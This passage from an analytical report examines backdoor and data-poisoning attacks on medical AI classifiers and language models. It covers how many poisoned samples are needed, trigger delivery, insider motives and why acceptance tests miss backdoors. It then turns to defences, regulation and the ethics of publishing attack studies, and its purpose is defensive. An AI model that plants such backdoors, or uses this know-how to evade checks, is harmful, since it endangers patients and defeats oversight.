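The insider's main difficulty is getting the poisoned data used in training. A hospital that buys a finished classifier may contribute no data to its training, and a developer whose own experts relabel the images would remove false labels. To get past relabeling, the insider would need a clean-label attack, which alters images but leaves their labels correct.

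Gu and colleagues looked at the Caffe Model Zoo, a popular source of pre-trained models in 2017, and found that people often obtained models in ways that would let an outside attacker substitute a backdoored one. It is less certain that the backdoor would survive further training. *CleanCLIP* (2023) found that further training on labelled photographs removed a backdoor from a model that links images with captions, however many poisoned examples had created it. Song and colleagues similarly found that fine-tuning nearly eliminated a patch trigger, though neither experiment used medical images.

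Delivering the trigger is probably the outsider's hardest step. They could choose a feature that occurs naturally in some scans, such as a type of implant, which nobody would have to add. But a feature common enough to affect many patients would also appear in the developer's test images, where the errors would show up. A rare pattern would avoid this, but someone would have to put it into the scan.

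An employee of a model supplier has some of the advantages of both attackers, because they have inside access to a product that many hospitals use. They would still need a way to deliver the trigger.

### The claim that 100 to 500 samples are enough

Abtahi, Seoane and colleagues give the most alarming estimate of the insider threat in *Data Poisoning Vulnerabilities Across Health Care Artificial Intelligence Architectures* (*Journal of Medical Internet Research*, 2026). They conclude that 100 to 500 poisoned samples can compromise a health care AI system whatever the size of its training set, typically with success rates of 60% or more. In their opening example, an insider slips about 250 altered images into a set of a million, and the resulting model misses early lung cancers in certain groups of patients.

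Abtahi and colleagues reviewed 41 security studies and built eight scenarios from them, including tampering with X-ray archives, organ allocation and operating-room schedules. They ran no attacks themselves, and they call the scenarios projections, not documented incidents. They rate their confidence in five scenarios as "medium", meaning that the support comes from related fields, and in three as "low". None is rated "high", which would require direct support from experiments relevant to health care.

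Nobody has measured how long an attack would go unnoticed, so the article's estimates rest on expert judgement. They vary within the article, from 6–12 months in the abstract to 6–24 months in the results, with longer periods for some scenarios. They are still reasonable inputs for planning.

The figures for image classifiers have less experimental support than they appear to. For convolutional networks, the usual type in radiology, Abtahi and colleagues give 100 to 500 poisoned samples in sets of 10,000 to a million images, citing the 2019 journal version of *BadNets*. The 2017 version used handwritten digits and 8,612 images of traffic signs, with no medical images and no set of a million. Its text describes the digit attack as succeeding when 10% of the training images were poisoned, which is thousands of images. For vision transformers, a newer type of image network, Abtahi and colleagues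 cite a 2018 conference paper, published two years before vision transformers were introduced.

They also argue that 250 samples are enough because training repeats each one three to five times, for a total of 750 to 1,250 exposures. But training repeats every clean image equally often, so the ratio of these samples to clean images stays the same.

The lung cancer example has a further problem because its trigger is membership of a demographic group, and the clean data contain many correctly labelled images from that group. Suppose the group accounts for 100,000 of the million images, and 5,000 of those show cancer. The training data would then contain 5,000 true labels that contradict the 250 false ones. When the trigger is a small mark that appears only in poisoned images, no true labels contradict the false ones, so results for artificial triggers are weak evidence about this scenario.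 A developer who compared accuracy between groups would also notice an attack on a whole group, but not one that used an artificial trigger.

Abtahi put the claim more cautiously in an interview with Karolinska Institutet, *AI's promise in health care comes with a hidden vulnerability* (2026), saying that 100 to 500 samples can be enough "in some settings". The experiments support that wording much better.

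### Does the fixed number carry over to scans and signals?

The idea that a backdoor needs a fixed number of poisoned samples comes from research on language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters. Their backdoor made a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. It did not work with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the largest models, those 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

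The number of poisoned examples also mattered most when the team fine-tuned existing models, even as the clean examples increased from 1,000 to 100,000. But the team did not test whether a backdoor planted early in training would survive realistic safety training later. In a smaller experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor.

The number of poisoned examples needed to create a backdoor varies with the behaviour it triggers. *SilentCall* (2026) describes 161 training runs on one language model, with a backdoor that makes it issue hidden commands to other software. Again, success depended on the number of poisoned examples rather than their share of the data. No run with fewer than 750 poisoned examples produced a reliable backdoor, even when they made up nearly half of the data, and success became common only from about 1,000.

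*Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021) reports the closest test on images, using models that learn from captioned photographs. With 300 poisoned images, the backdoor was equally strong whether the training set held 50,000 images or three million. With 75, it stayed strong in sets of up to a million images but weakened at two and three million. These tests measured how similarly the model represented two images containing the trigger, which is only an indirect indicator of the attack success rate. When measured directly, the success rate was about 50% with 300 poisoned images in three million.

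In *CleanCLIP*, by contrast, 75 poisoned images in the same three-million-image collection gave a success rate of 95%. Similar numbers of poisoned images can thus give very different results in different studies, presumably because the training and the trigger differ. *Test-Time Attention Purification for Backdoored Large Vision Language Models* (2026) tested three kinds of trigger in a model that answers questions about pictures. They worked between 57% and 100% of the time when 1% of the data was poisoned, and never at 0.1%. The experiment changed the number and the share of poisoned examples together, so it can't show which one caused the triggers to fail.

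Most medical classifiers learn from labelled images, not captions. For this kind of training, *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* (2025) says an attacker usually needs to poison 1% to 10% of the data, compared with 0.01% for models trained on captions. The lowest poisoning rates in the X-ray and EEG experiments described earlier were also about 1%. At that rate, 47 poisoned X-rays were enough in one small dataset, but no one tested whether 47 would also be enough in a much larger one.

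A theoretical result suggests what might happen. Seddik and Seddik (2026), in *Why Backdooring Neural Networks is so Easy?*, analysed a simplified classifier and worked out how strong a trigger must be to reach a given success rate. Writing α for the trigger's strength and π for the poisoned share of the class under attack, they found:

$$\alpha \propto \pi^{-1/4}$$

If an attacker still poisons only 250 images when the dataset grows from 10,000 to a million, the poisoned share falls by a factor of 100. The trigger must then be about 3.2 times as strong, since the fourth root of 100 is about 3.2. For a model that cannot adapt its internal features to the data, the exponent is –1/2 and the trigger must be ten times as strong. In this theory, a larger dataset gives some protection, but much less than one might expect. A solid white patch may already be strong enough to work in the larger dataset,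 but a faint pulse in an EEG may not be. The formula assumes two classes and idealised data, and Seddik and Seddik tested it only with poisoned shares of 1% and above.

The dispute makes little difference for many medical datasets. Abtahi and colleagues note that specialised collections often hold 10,000 to 50,000 images. In collections of that size, 250 poisoned images would make up between 0.5% and 2.5% of the data, and the higher rate is well within the range where attacks on labelled images have worked. In a set of a million, 250 images are 0.025%, one-fortieth of the lowest rate in the X-ray and EEG tests. The claim is therefore plausible for a small hospital dataset but untested for a very large one. Settling it would require an experiment that keeps the number of poisoned scans or recordings fixed while adding clean data.

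Poisoning can also harm medical language models without a trigger. *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (2025), a summary from the US government patient-safety service AHRQ PSNet, describes an experiment that Alber and colleagues published in *Nature Medicine*. They put false medical information into a popular training dataset, and even a small amount led to models that could endanger patients. These models write text and the false information affects their ordinary answers, so the experiment is not evidence about hidden triggers in scan or signal classifiers.

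### Getting a signal into a real recording

Most medical backdoor studies add the trigger to a stored file. Ono and colleagues tested how much harder it is to interfere with a live recording, using adversarial examples rather than backdoor triggers. They designed two short signals that make a heartbeat classifier report an irregular beat. In simulation, these worked 65.4% and 56.2% of the time.

They then added the signals electrically to the readings from an electrode on a healthy volunteer's chest. They made ten two-minute recordings with each signal, injecting it 40 times per recording. On average, one signal produced only about five extra false beats per recording and the other about three, or roughly 12% and 8% of the injections. Imperfect timing and electrical noise probably account for much of the loss in effectiveness.

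A backdoor might lose less effectiveness, because the attacker could train the model to respond to a signal that the hardware preserves well. The experiment is still a reason not to assume that a 95% success rate on stored recordings would hold at the bedside. An attacker who can alter the stored file avoids this problem, but needs access to the hospital's systems.

Ono and colleagues concluded that hospital staff were the most likely attackers, since they handle the equipment and might learn how the classifier works. The attack seldom succeeded, even though it was designed with full knowledge of the classifier. They added that a specialist could become suspicious just by looking at the trace.

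### Who would bother?

Researchers most often propose money as the motive for an attack. Nwadike and colleagues cite an estimate that fraud accounts for 3% to 15% of the $3.3 trillion the United States spends on health care each year, or roughly $100 billion to $500 billion. They suggest that practitioners could want more diagnoses to claim higher payments, and that companies could want to influence drug or device approvals. Ono and colleagues also name patients who want to avoid the cost of treatment, and insurers, who have a strong financial interest but little access to the equipment. Abtahi and colleagues also list sabotage, harm to rivals and ideological hostility to a group of patients.

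These motives require different backdoors. A dishonest clinic would want the classifier to label healthy scans as diseased, while someone trying to injure patients or avoid paying for their care would want it to label diseased scans as healthy. Most of the attacks on heart signals and X-rays described earlier aimed at only one of these outcomes, so a high success rate does not show that the opposite attack would work.

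The scale of health care fraud shows that dishonest people work in the system, but not that they would use a backdoor. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (2023), Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues argue that attackers in practice prefer simple methods to the mathematically optimised ones that researchers study. Their evidence included phishing pages that got past a machine-learning detector through tricks such as blurred or cropped logos.

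The objection that attackers have easier methods is strong in medicine. A clinic can bill for a test it never performed. An employee with access to the image archive can edit a report or swap two patients' scans in minutes, whereas it may take months before a model trained on poisoned data is in use. Abtahi and colleagues' most elaborate scenario needs 200 to 500 people to make scripted visits to doctors over 12 to 18 months, at a cost of $20,000 to $200,000. A large company could easily afford that, but any of the participants could expose the scheme.

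But part of the objection does not apply to backdoors. A basic attack with a patch and false labels requires no optimisation, and Carlini and Terzis needed no new technical ideas for their attack. Insiders and suppliers also face different obstacles from an outside criminal. Someone who already labels training images can mislabel a few hundred with little extra effort. Editing reports leaves a separate trace for each patient, while a backdoor can be reused and its errors look like the model's ordinary mistakes. A supplier's employee could affect patients at hospitals they could never enter, and Abtahi and colleagues describe a hypothetical case in which a compromised supplier reaches 50 to 200 institutions.

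This reply makes a backdoor plausible for someone who already has access and wants repeated, deniable errors, but it is much less convincing for someone who wants to change one patient's result. Billing fraud can mostly be done by easier methods, unless an insurer runs its own classifier on the scans before it pays. Even then, a clinic that controls the scan but not the insurer's model would find an adversarial example more useful than a backdoor.

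### Known incidents

None of the medical studies described so far reports a backdoor in a clinical product, and Abtahi and colleagues list no documented case either. Abtahi told Karolinska Institutet in February 2026 that their article does not suggest such attacks are happening. Their review covered research papers, not hospital incident files or regulators' databases. A systematic search of those records up to the end of 2026 would be better evidence, but none of these works contains one.

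In 2023, as a demonstration, the company Mithril Security altered an open language model to give a false answer and uploaded it to the public repository Hugging Face under a name resembling the original developer's. In 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 models on the same site that could run harmful code on a user's computer. These cases make it credible that an attacker could upload a harmful model, but neither involved a medical classifier with a hidden trigger.

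A backdoor can even arise without an attacker. *Detecting Backdoor Samples in Contrastive Language Image Pretraining* reports an accidental backdoor in a public collection of three million captioned images and in a popular open-source model trained on them. The researchers found it because they were testing a method for detecting backdoors, and few users of such a model would run that kind of test.

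The lack of reported medical cases is only weak evidence that no attacks have happened. A backdoored classifier passes its ordinary tests, a few extra missed diagnoses look like normal error, and a supplier that discovered tampering would have commercial reasons to keep quiet. If each attack had a 5% chance of becoming public, there would be about a 60% chance that ten attacks all stayed hidden, but less than a 1% chance that a hundred did. On that assumption, the lack of reports is good evidence against hundreds of attacks but hardly any evidence against a handful.

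## What developers, hospitals and regulators can learn from attack studies

Attack studies are good evidence of which ordinary checks a backdoor would pass, though they are a poor guide to how likely an attack is. The most important of these checks is the acceptance test, in which a buyer measures a classifier's accuracy on typical cases. In the chest X-ray study by Nwadike and colleagues, the backdoored network scored slightly higher on clean images than the one without a backdoor, so a buyer choosing on accuracy would have taken the backdoored one. A good score is therefore no evidence that a model has no hidden trigger, but the test is still worth running because it exposes poor models and accidental shortcuts.

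Several safeguards outside the model can limit the damage.

| Safeguard | Who can carry it out | Main cost | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Records of where data and models came from | Developer; hospital for the files it receives | Record-keeping | Tampering before the first record |
| Trusted clean dataset | Developer or hospital | Experts' time for labelling | Triggers, since it contains none |
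| Review of individual errors | Hospital, with the developer's help | Following up patients the model cleared | Errors that nobody discovers |
| Independent reading by a clinician | Hospital | Reading time for every scan | Cases the clinician also misreads; an insider who does the reading |
| Second model | Hospital or developer | A licence, and time to settle disagreements | Weaknesses that both models share |

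### Keeping records of origin

In the 2020 heartbeat study, the backdoor came with a downloaded model, so searching the user's own data would have missed it. In Tamang's experiment, about 47 altered X-rays were enough to plant a backdoor. If a supplier later reports a break-in, a developer without records of where its models and data came from can't tell which products are affected.

A useful record gives the source and version of each dataset and pre-trained model, and who could change it. It also includes a cryptographic hash of each file, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the file. Comparing the hash of a download with the one the original developer published would expose a substitute, such as the altered language model that Mithril Security uploaded under a lookalike name. This check would miss a backdoor already in the file when the developer computed the hash.

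Manufacturers of connected medical devices in the United States already have to list their software components. An "AI bill of materials" would extend that list to datasets and models. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Driving AI Transparency* (2026) links this idea to NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, which stresses the origin of data and the role of third parties. The records take little effort if a developer starts them when the project begins, but they may be impossible to reconstruct for a model built years ago.

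Hospitals depend on their suppliers to tell them where the components of an AI system came from. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Third-Party AI Risk and Supply Chain Transparency Guide* (2026) warns that hospitals often can't see which components came from subcontractors, offshore developers or open-source projects. The council is a US industry body that advises the government.

### Protecting a clean dataset

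Most of the repairs described earlier began with examples the researchers knew were clean. Without such data, a developer who discovers a backdoor can withdraw the model but can't safely repair it or check the repair.

The clean set must include enough cases of each disease to reveal damage to a single class, which Song and colleagues found after repairs. Three melanomas, for example, would be too few. Labelling is the main expense. If two radiologists each spend three minutes on each of 500 scans, they will work a total of 50 hours, and confirming the diagnoses by biopsy or follow-up takes longer.

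The test set also needs protection from the people who handle the training data. In its 2025 draft guidance, *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks manufacturers to keep test data away from the model's developers and says the data should generally come from different clinical sites. The FDA wants an unbiased estimate of performance, but the same separation makes it harder for one insider to corrupt both the training and test sets.

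The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Sector Publishes Previews to AI Cybersecurity Guidances* (2025) recommends secure, verifiable copies of models for recovery after an attack. However, a verified copy may contain the backdoor if the developer made it after the attack. Abtahi and colleagues estimate that an attack could go unnoticed for six months or more, so a month-old backup is a weak safeguard. The developer also needs older versions and the data to retrain the model.

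### Reviewing cases as well as averages

In the hypothetical hospital from the first section, the attack on 20 patients lowered sensitivity by an amount that chance could easily explain. But the model missed 67 patients instead of 50, and 19 of the 67 had the attacker's mark on their scans. A reviewer who opened all 67 files would find the same odd feature again and again, which is a much stronger warning than the drop in sensitivity.

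A hospital's review for backdoors starts with cases where the model's answer conflicts with a clinician's reading or a later test. Reviewers check confident errors first, because backdoored models often give the attacker's target class a very high probability. Reviewing 67 cases at ten minutes each takes about 11 hours. Finding them takes far more work, because the hospital has to learn what happened to patients whom the model cleared.

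The hospital should store the exact file that the model received and the version of the model that processed it. Compressing or re-exporting the file may remove the trigger, and an updated model may no longer respond to it. A reviewer won't see a trigger that is spread faintly across the whole image, like the one Feng and colleagues designed, but the affected cases might still share a scanner, an operator or a time of day.

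In its draft, the FDA suggests that manufacturers monitor changes in patient populations, shifts in input data and corrupted inputs. These are mostly trends across many cases, and an attack on a few patients could leave them all unchanged. The FDA also says it generally does not require a monitoring plan for devices cleared through the 510(k) route, which is for products substantially equivalent to existing ones. Hospitals may therefore have to arrange reviews of individual cases themselves.

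### Getting a second opinion

A radiologist's independent reading protects against any trigger that makes the model misclassify a scan but leaves the signs of disease visible. It works best if the radiologist reads the scan before seeing the model's answer, because someone who has already seen "normal" may look less carefully. However, it takes time that the classifier may have been bought to save.

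A second model would create less work for radiologists. Suppose the same invented hospital adds one that is as accurate as the first, makes independent errors and does not respond to the trigger. During the attack, the first model labels 8,617 scans normal, of which 67 show disease. The second model would flag about 60 of those 67, along with 855 healthy scans. Radiologists would read about 915 extra scans, or roughly 15 for each missed patient they found.

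Only about 17 of the 60 would be patients the attacker had marked. The other 43 would be ordinary misses, so the hospital would benefit from the second model even without an attack. These figures are optimistic, since a scan that is hard for one model is often hard for another.

The two models also need to come from different pre-trained models, because two products built on the same tampered model could share a backdoor. Similarly, the private EEG models in *SW-ProxyCE* shared a weakness to adversarial examples with the public model they came from. A buyer can't rule out a shared backdoor without knowing which pre-trained model each supplier used.

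### Example: a hospital buys an X-ray classifier

A hypothetical 300-bed US hospital wants software to label chest X-rays "pneumonia" or "normal", but has no access to the software's training data or weights.

A hospital can start with public documents. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA keeps a list of AI-enabled devices it has authorised. Most authorisations come with a public summary. The FDA's draft guidance recommends that the summary describe the type of model, the size and source of the datasets, and how the manufacturer kept test data independent of training data. Manufacturers may leave out trade secrets, so the summary is unlikely to show where every image or weight came from.

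Next, the hospital decides how much depends on the software. The Health Sector Coordinating Council rates AI products by the harm a failure could cause. Decision support counts as "medium" if clinicians review every output and make the final decision, while a system that diagnoses without a physician's review is "critical". The same classifier could fall into either group. A hospital that lets it clear scans as normal without a physician's review gives up the safeguard that works against the widest range of triggers.

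The hospital can then ask the supplier:

- Which pre-trained model did you start from, where did you get it, and did you check its hash?
- Who could add images or change labels, and did a second person check their work?
- Did you search the training data for poisoned examples, by what method, and what did you find?
- Does your threat model cover poisoned data and tampered models?
- Will you tell us before each update, and can we return to the previous version?

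A small hospital may have too little bargaining power to get full answers from a supplier, but a group of hospitals that buys together could make them a condition of the contract. Even full answers are only the supplier's account unless the hospital or an outside auditor can inspect the records.

A hospital can run some tests just by sending scans to the software and reading the results. The council recommends trying a product in a staging environment, a separate copy of the hospital's systems where errors can't reach patients. The hospital could first run 300 past scans with confirmed pneumonia and 300 from healthy patients. If the software finds 90% of the pneumonia cases, the margin of error is about 3.4 percentage points either way. That is precise enough to reveal a model that fails on local patients, but the test doesn't check for triggers.

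A hospital can look for triggers by adding a mark to scans that the software correctly labelled "pneumonia" and checking whether the answer changes to "normal". Each mark needs only about ten scans, because a trigger that works 90% of the time has only about a one in 7,000 chance of changing fewer than five of the ten answers. It is therefore better to try many marks on ten scans each than one mark on hundreds. Testing 200 marks takes 2,000 runs, which a technician can automate.

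Sensible patterns to test include side markers, tape and monitoring leads, which appear on real X-rays, as well as plain squares near the edges. If one changes most of the model's answers, the cause could be a backdoor or an accidental shortcut, and the hospital should not use the product until the supplier has explained it. If none does, the hospital has ruled out 200 patterns from a practically unlimited number and learned almost nothing about faint triggers that cover the whole image.

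The hospital can also run each scan twice, the second time after mild compression or blurring, and look for answers that change from "normal" to "pneumonia". This test could reveal a trigger that these changes disrupt, even if no one knows what the trigger looks like. It would miss many others, since compression and blurring often failed to stop the attack on medical foundation models.

To test an ECG classifier, the hospital would replay stored recordings of abnormal heartbeats with common interference added, such as mains hum or noise from a loose electrode. It should send them through the product's own signal filters, because these may remove a trigger or change its shape. It should also ask whether the supplier tested the classifier on new patients, because the standard research protocol tests it on later beats from recordings that were partly used to train it.

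A hospital could run the software for three months while radiologists work as usual without seeing its answers. It would review each case where the software and the radiologists disagreed. This delays the benefit of the purchase and would expose an attack only if someone used the trigger during those months. The hospital needs to repeat the main tests after every update, because an update can replace the tested weights.

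Someone at each hospital has to be responsible for this work. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's *Health Industry AI Cyber Governance Framework Implementation Guide* (2026) recommends that hospitals with 200 to 500 beds set up a standing AI subcommittee with clinical, security, privacy and legal members. Smaller hospitals can give the work to an existing committee and a part-time coordinator, though they may need outside help with the technical tests.

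### Binding rules and recommendations

Few of these safeguards are legally required. Two other documents matter in the United States. The FDA issued *Cybersecurity in Medical Devices* (2026) as final guidance on February 3. The Association for the Advancement of Medical Instrumentation (AAMI), which writes standards for medical devices, published *Cybersecurity considerations unique to machine learning–enabled medical devices* (2025), known as CR515.

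| Document | Legal force | Content on poisoning |
|---|---|---|
| Section 524B of the US Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act | Binding for "cyber devices" | No specific duty on training data |
| FDA draft on AI-enabled devices, January 2025 | Recommendation, still a draft in October 2026 | Names data poisoning and backdoors, with possible controls |
| FDA cybersecurity guidance, February 2026 | Recommendation, final | General advice on data integrity and threat models |
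| AAMI report CR515, June 2025 | Voluntary, recognised by the FDA | Lists poisoning that introduces backdoors as a threat |
| Health Sector Coordinating Council guides, April and June 2026 | Voluntary | Cover supply chains in detail and name poisoning in general terms |
| EU AI Act, Article 15 | Binding once it applies | Names poisoned training data and poisoned pre-trained components |

Section 524B covers devices that contain software, can connect to the internet and could be vulnerable to cyberattack. According to *FDA Cybersecurity Guidance*, a page by Blue Goat Cyber, which sells security services to device makers, the law requires a software component list and a plan for handling weaknesses found after sale. Manufacturers must also report deaths, serious injuries and certain malfunctions to the FDA. These duties would apply to a hidden backdoor only after someone had noticed its effects.

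The FDA has not finished its AI guidance. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that the agency made the final version one of its top priorities for the fiscal year that began in October 2026. The final version would not bind manufacturers, who may use another approach if it satisfies the law.

The draft usefully asks manufacturers to state which dataset a pre-trained model learned from and how they obtained the model. Its advice on testing is less suited to backdoors. It recommends at least penetration testing, in which specialists try to break into the system, and fuzz testing, which sends the system malformed inputs. A device could pass both tests and still have a backdoor, because an X-ray containing a trigger is a well-formed image and a backdoor can arrive inside a legitimate file without any break-in.

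The draft also suggests checking data for anomalies, verifying hashes and using adversarial training, which teaches a model to resist altered inputs. Checking data for anomalies is also what worked in Tamang's X-ray experiment. Adversarial training is aimed mainly at adversarial examples, and none of the medical experiments described earlier shows that it removes a backdoor.

The FDA's February 2026 cybersecurity guidance changed little for AI. *FDA Updates Cybersecurity Guidance* (2026), from the testing and certification organisation NSF, describes the update as aligning the guidance with new quality-management rules without adding technical requirements. Blue Goat Cyber notes that the text does not use the word "poisoning", but argues that its advice on data integrity and change control applies to how a model learns.

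CR515 deals with the threat more directly. It lists 15 types of threat, including manipulated training data or model parameters that introduce backdoors, and compromised third-party components, according to Hogan Lovells' *FDA's Evolving Cybersecurity Expectations for AI/ML submissions*. The FDA's recognition of the report took effect on February 19, 2026. Arnett points out in *FDA Recognizes AAMI CR515 AI/ML-Enabled Device Cybersecurity* that recognition does not make the report compulsory, but it gives manufacturers a reference point and hospitals something to ask about before they buy. The report has 26 pages and costs $189.

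FDA recommendations can affect what companies do even when they aren't legally binding. Hogan Lovells, a law firm that advises device makers, reports a "dramatic increase" in FDA questions about AI security, including data poisoning. Some of the questions concerned products that never connect to the internet. The firm gives no figures and earns money from such advice, but its account fits the way reviewers use guidance. A manufacturer that wants a quick decision has a strong reason to answer their questions.

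The Health Sector Coordinating Council uses "must" for baseline measures in its June guide, but the guide is voluntary. A measure becomes binding only when a hospital adopts it as an internal rule or writes it into a contract.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be accurate, robust and secure throughout their life. These systems include medical software that needs an outside body's approval under EU device law, as most diagnostic software does. Where appropriate, providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to attacks on the training data or on pre-trained components. A supplier that fine-tunes a downloaded model therefore has to consider whether the model was tampered with before the download. But the article doesn't specify a test or a maximum attack success rate.

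The act, as adopted in 2024, applies these duties to medical devices from August 2, 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest. Manufacturers need to check the amended text for the current date.

### Did attack studies influence these documents?

The FDA's draft uses terms from security research, such as data poisoning, model evasion and backdoors, so attack studies probably influenced it indirectly. But its cybersecurity section cites only other FDA guidance and no attack studies, although other parts of the draft cite research, for example on bias in prediction models. The draft mentions backdoors only as a way to make a model biased, whereas in most of the medical experiments, the backdoor responded to an artificial mark on any patient's scan.

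The best evidence of direct influence concerns an adversarial example rather than a backdoor. Pat Baird of Philips, who later co-chaired the AAMI committee behind CR515, saw a demonstration in which changing 13 pixels in a non-medical photograph made a classifier report a toaster with high confidence. Changing the pixels of a finished photograph is an adversarial example, although an article in the trade magazine TechNation presents it as data poisoning. The article calls the demonstration Baird's "tipping point" and describes a workshop that AAMI then held to classify threats to machine learning. That workshop was apparently the origin of CR515, a standard that also covers backdoors.

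The Health Sector Coordinating Council listed poisoning among the weaknesses of medical AI in a 2023 paper, according to TechInformed's *HSCC issues healthcare guide for third-party AI risk*. The council says its April guide draws on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. NIST's separate report on attacks credits Gu and colleagues' 2017 experiments, so NIST is a plausible route from laboratory studies to health policy. This link does not establish that any particular medical backdoor study changed what the council, the FDA or AAMI recommended.

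## The argument for publishing attack studies

Official guidance now lists backdoors among the threats to medical AI, and probably would not if nobody had published an attack. But anyone who wants to defraud an insurer or harm a patient can read the same papers, so researchers have to decide how much of their work to make public.

Philosophers call the risk of harm from publishing an information hazard, which *Information Hazards* (Bostrom, 2011) defines as a risk that arises when true information that may cause harm, or help someone cause it, spreads or might spread. A data hazard comes from specific data, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. An idea hazard comes from a general idea, even without the details. An attention hazard comes from pointing people to something already known. For medical backdoors, a file with a working trigger would be a data hazard, the finding that false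 labels can plant hidden behaviour would be an idea hazard, and a 99% success rate in the title of a paper on hospital classifiers would be an attention hazard.

Bostrom's definition of an information hazard covers only true information, so an inflated success rate does not qualify. It could still attract attackers or lead a hospital to spend money on the wrong defence.

### One faulty product or a whole class of systems

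When a flaw affects only one product, a single company can usually fix it. Researchers who find such flaws in software tend to warn the company before they publish. Once customers have installed the fix, the details are of little use to an attacker.

A feasibility study of medical backdoors differs from a report of a flaw in a specific product. The 2020 heartbeat study, for example, attacked research networks trained on public data, so no single company could have repaired the weakness. Many developers would have to change how they obtain data and models to fix it, and an attacker might still find the method useful years later. But such a study doesn't tell an attacker which hospital's product to target or how to get into it. A report of a backdoor in a named X-ray product would be much more urgent for patients and for anyone hoping to exploit it.

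The argument for publishing feasibility studies has four premises:

1. Defenders learn something they would not otherwise know.
2. Attackers gain little that they could not find themselves.
3. Defenders can act on what they learn.
4. No more restricted form of release would do as much good.

Publishing an attack study is better than withholding it if defenders learn something they can use and attackers gain little. Sharing only part of the work might do as much good with less risk, so this argument doesn't show that researchers should publish everything. Both conditions are also matters of degree. If attackers learned nothing from a paper, even a small benefit to hospitals would justify publishing it.

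### Weighing attackers against defenders

In *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, Shevlane and Dafoe (2020) describe the factors that determine whether a publication helps attackers or defenders more. They wrote the paper after OpenAI delayed releasing its language model GPT-2 for fear of misuse. The last column of the table below applies their factors to medical backdoors.

| Side | Factor | Question | Medical backdoors |
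|---|---|---|---|
| Attackers | Independent discovery | Could they find the method themselves? | Many could for a simple patch, fewer for a faint trigger |
| Attackers | Sharing | Would they pass it on to each other? | Unknown |
| Attackers | Publication by others | Will another group publish it anyway? | Probably, but Shevlane and Dafoe would not count this |
| Attackers | Receptiveness | Will they read and understand the paper? | More likely for a supplier's engineer than for a billing clerk |
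| Attackers | Sufficiency | Does the paper contain all they need? | No, they also need access and a way to deliver the trigger |
| Both | Transferability | Can knowledge meant for defence help an attack, or the reverse? | Yes, in both directions |
| Defenders | Own discovery | Would they have known anyway? | Some developers would, most hospitals would not |
| Defenders | Ability to apply it | Can they understand and use it? | Hospitals often need outside help |
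| Defenders | Resources | How many more people will look for a solution? | Many for photographs, few for ECG and EEG |
| Defenders | Available solutions | Can a small change remove the weakness, or can they detect the attack? | Repair is partial, and the best detection needs the training data |
| Defenders | Cost of spreading a solution | Can one party impose it, or must many people act? | Each supplier and hospital has to act |

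Each of these factors matters more when an attack could do more harm. Shevlane and Dafoe also recommend judging a line of research as a whole, because later papers may remove whatever made the first one harmless. This has happened in backdoor research, which moved from visible patches to triggers that are hard to see.

Their framework covers only security and leaves out the other benefits of open science, such as faster progress and public oversight of laboratories. A publication that helps attackers slightly more than defenders might therefore still be worthwhile.

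### Whether defenders learn anything new

Developers have been able to read about backdoors since 2017. Shevlane and Dafoe point out that if a technology has one obvious form of misuse, raising the alarm again is redundant. A well-informed developer would learn almost nothing from one more experiment showing that a white square makes an image classifier mislabel images.

However, later studies added details that matter for defence. They showed that an explanation map can look normal despite a trigger, and that an older statistical method does not reliably protect an EEG system. A useful test of a paper is whether a developer or hospital would do anything differently after reading it. A study without a baseline success rate often fails this test.

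The value of a paper also depends on who the defenders are. Shevlane and Dafoe use Facebook as an example of a defender that employs many AI researchers and would probably find the important insights itself. Most hospitals don't have that expertise, so they have more to learn from publications but are less likely to read a machine-learning paper. Much of the benefit therefore depends on suppliers, regulators and standards bodies turning the results into advice.

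### What attackers gain

People who publish an attack often argue that a capable attacker could have worked it out alone. That may be true of a government agency, but Shevlane and Dafoe object that researchers have to consider all potential wrongdoers, not just the most capable. Publication most helps people in what Shevlane and Dafoe call a "Goldilocks zone", who are skilled enough to use the method but not to discover it.

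Suppose 100 people have a motive and access to a hospital's training data. Five could devise a certain attack alone, and 15 could carry it out after reading a paper, so publication adds ten possible attackers. If the researchers also released a program that 40 of the 100 could use, the paper and program together would add 35.

This zone is probably narrow for the basic backdoor. The method is simple and has been public for years, and the main obstacles are getting into the training data and delivering the trigger. A typical paper helps with neither. The zone is wider for a trigger designed to survive several defences, because designing one takes skill and many experiments.

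Bostrom's attention hazard applies even to familiar methods. Someone who wants to do harm has many methods to choose from, and a paper that singles out an especially effective one shortens the search. The effect is hard to measure, but it is a reason for researchers not to publicize a medical attack more dramatically than the evidence warrants.

Researchers also defend publication by saying that another group would soon publish the same result. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and have each researcher ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow. That is sensible for predictions about what others will publish, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. Shevlane and Dafoe also exclude the argument that a paper adds little to the existing literature. This is less convincing, because attackers already have what was in the 2017 experiments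 and no rule adopted now can withdraw them.

### Defending a system without a patch

Publishing software flaws usually improves security because programmers can often write a patch within weeks. The patch removes the flaw completely, and automatic updates deliver it to users. Shevlane and Dafoe contrast this with a weakness in door locks that a researcher published in 2003. In many large buildings one master key opens every door, and an ordinary key was enough to work out the master. The only complete remedy was to replace the whole system, building by building. Locksmiths called the researcher irresponsible.

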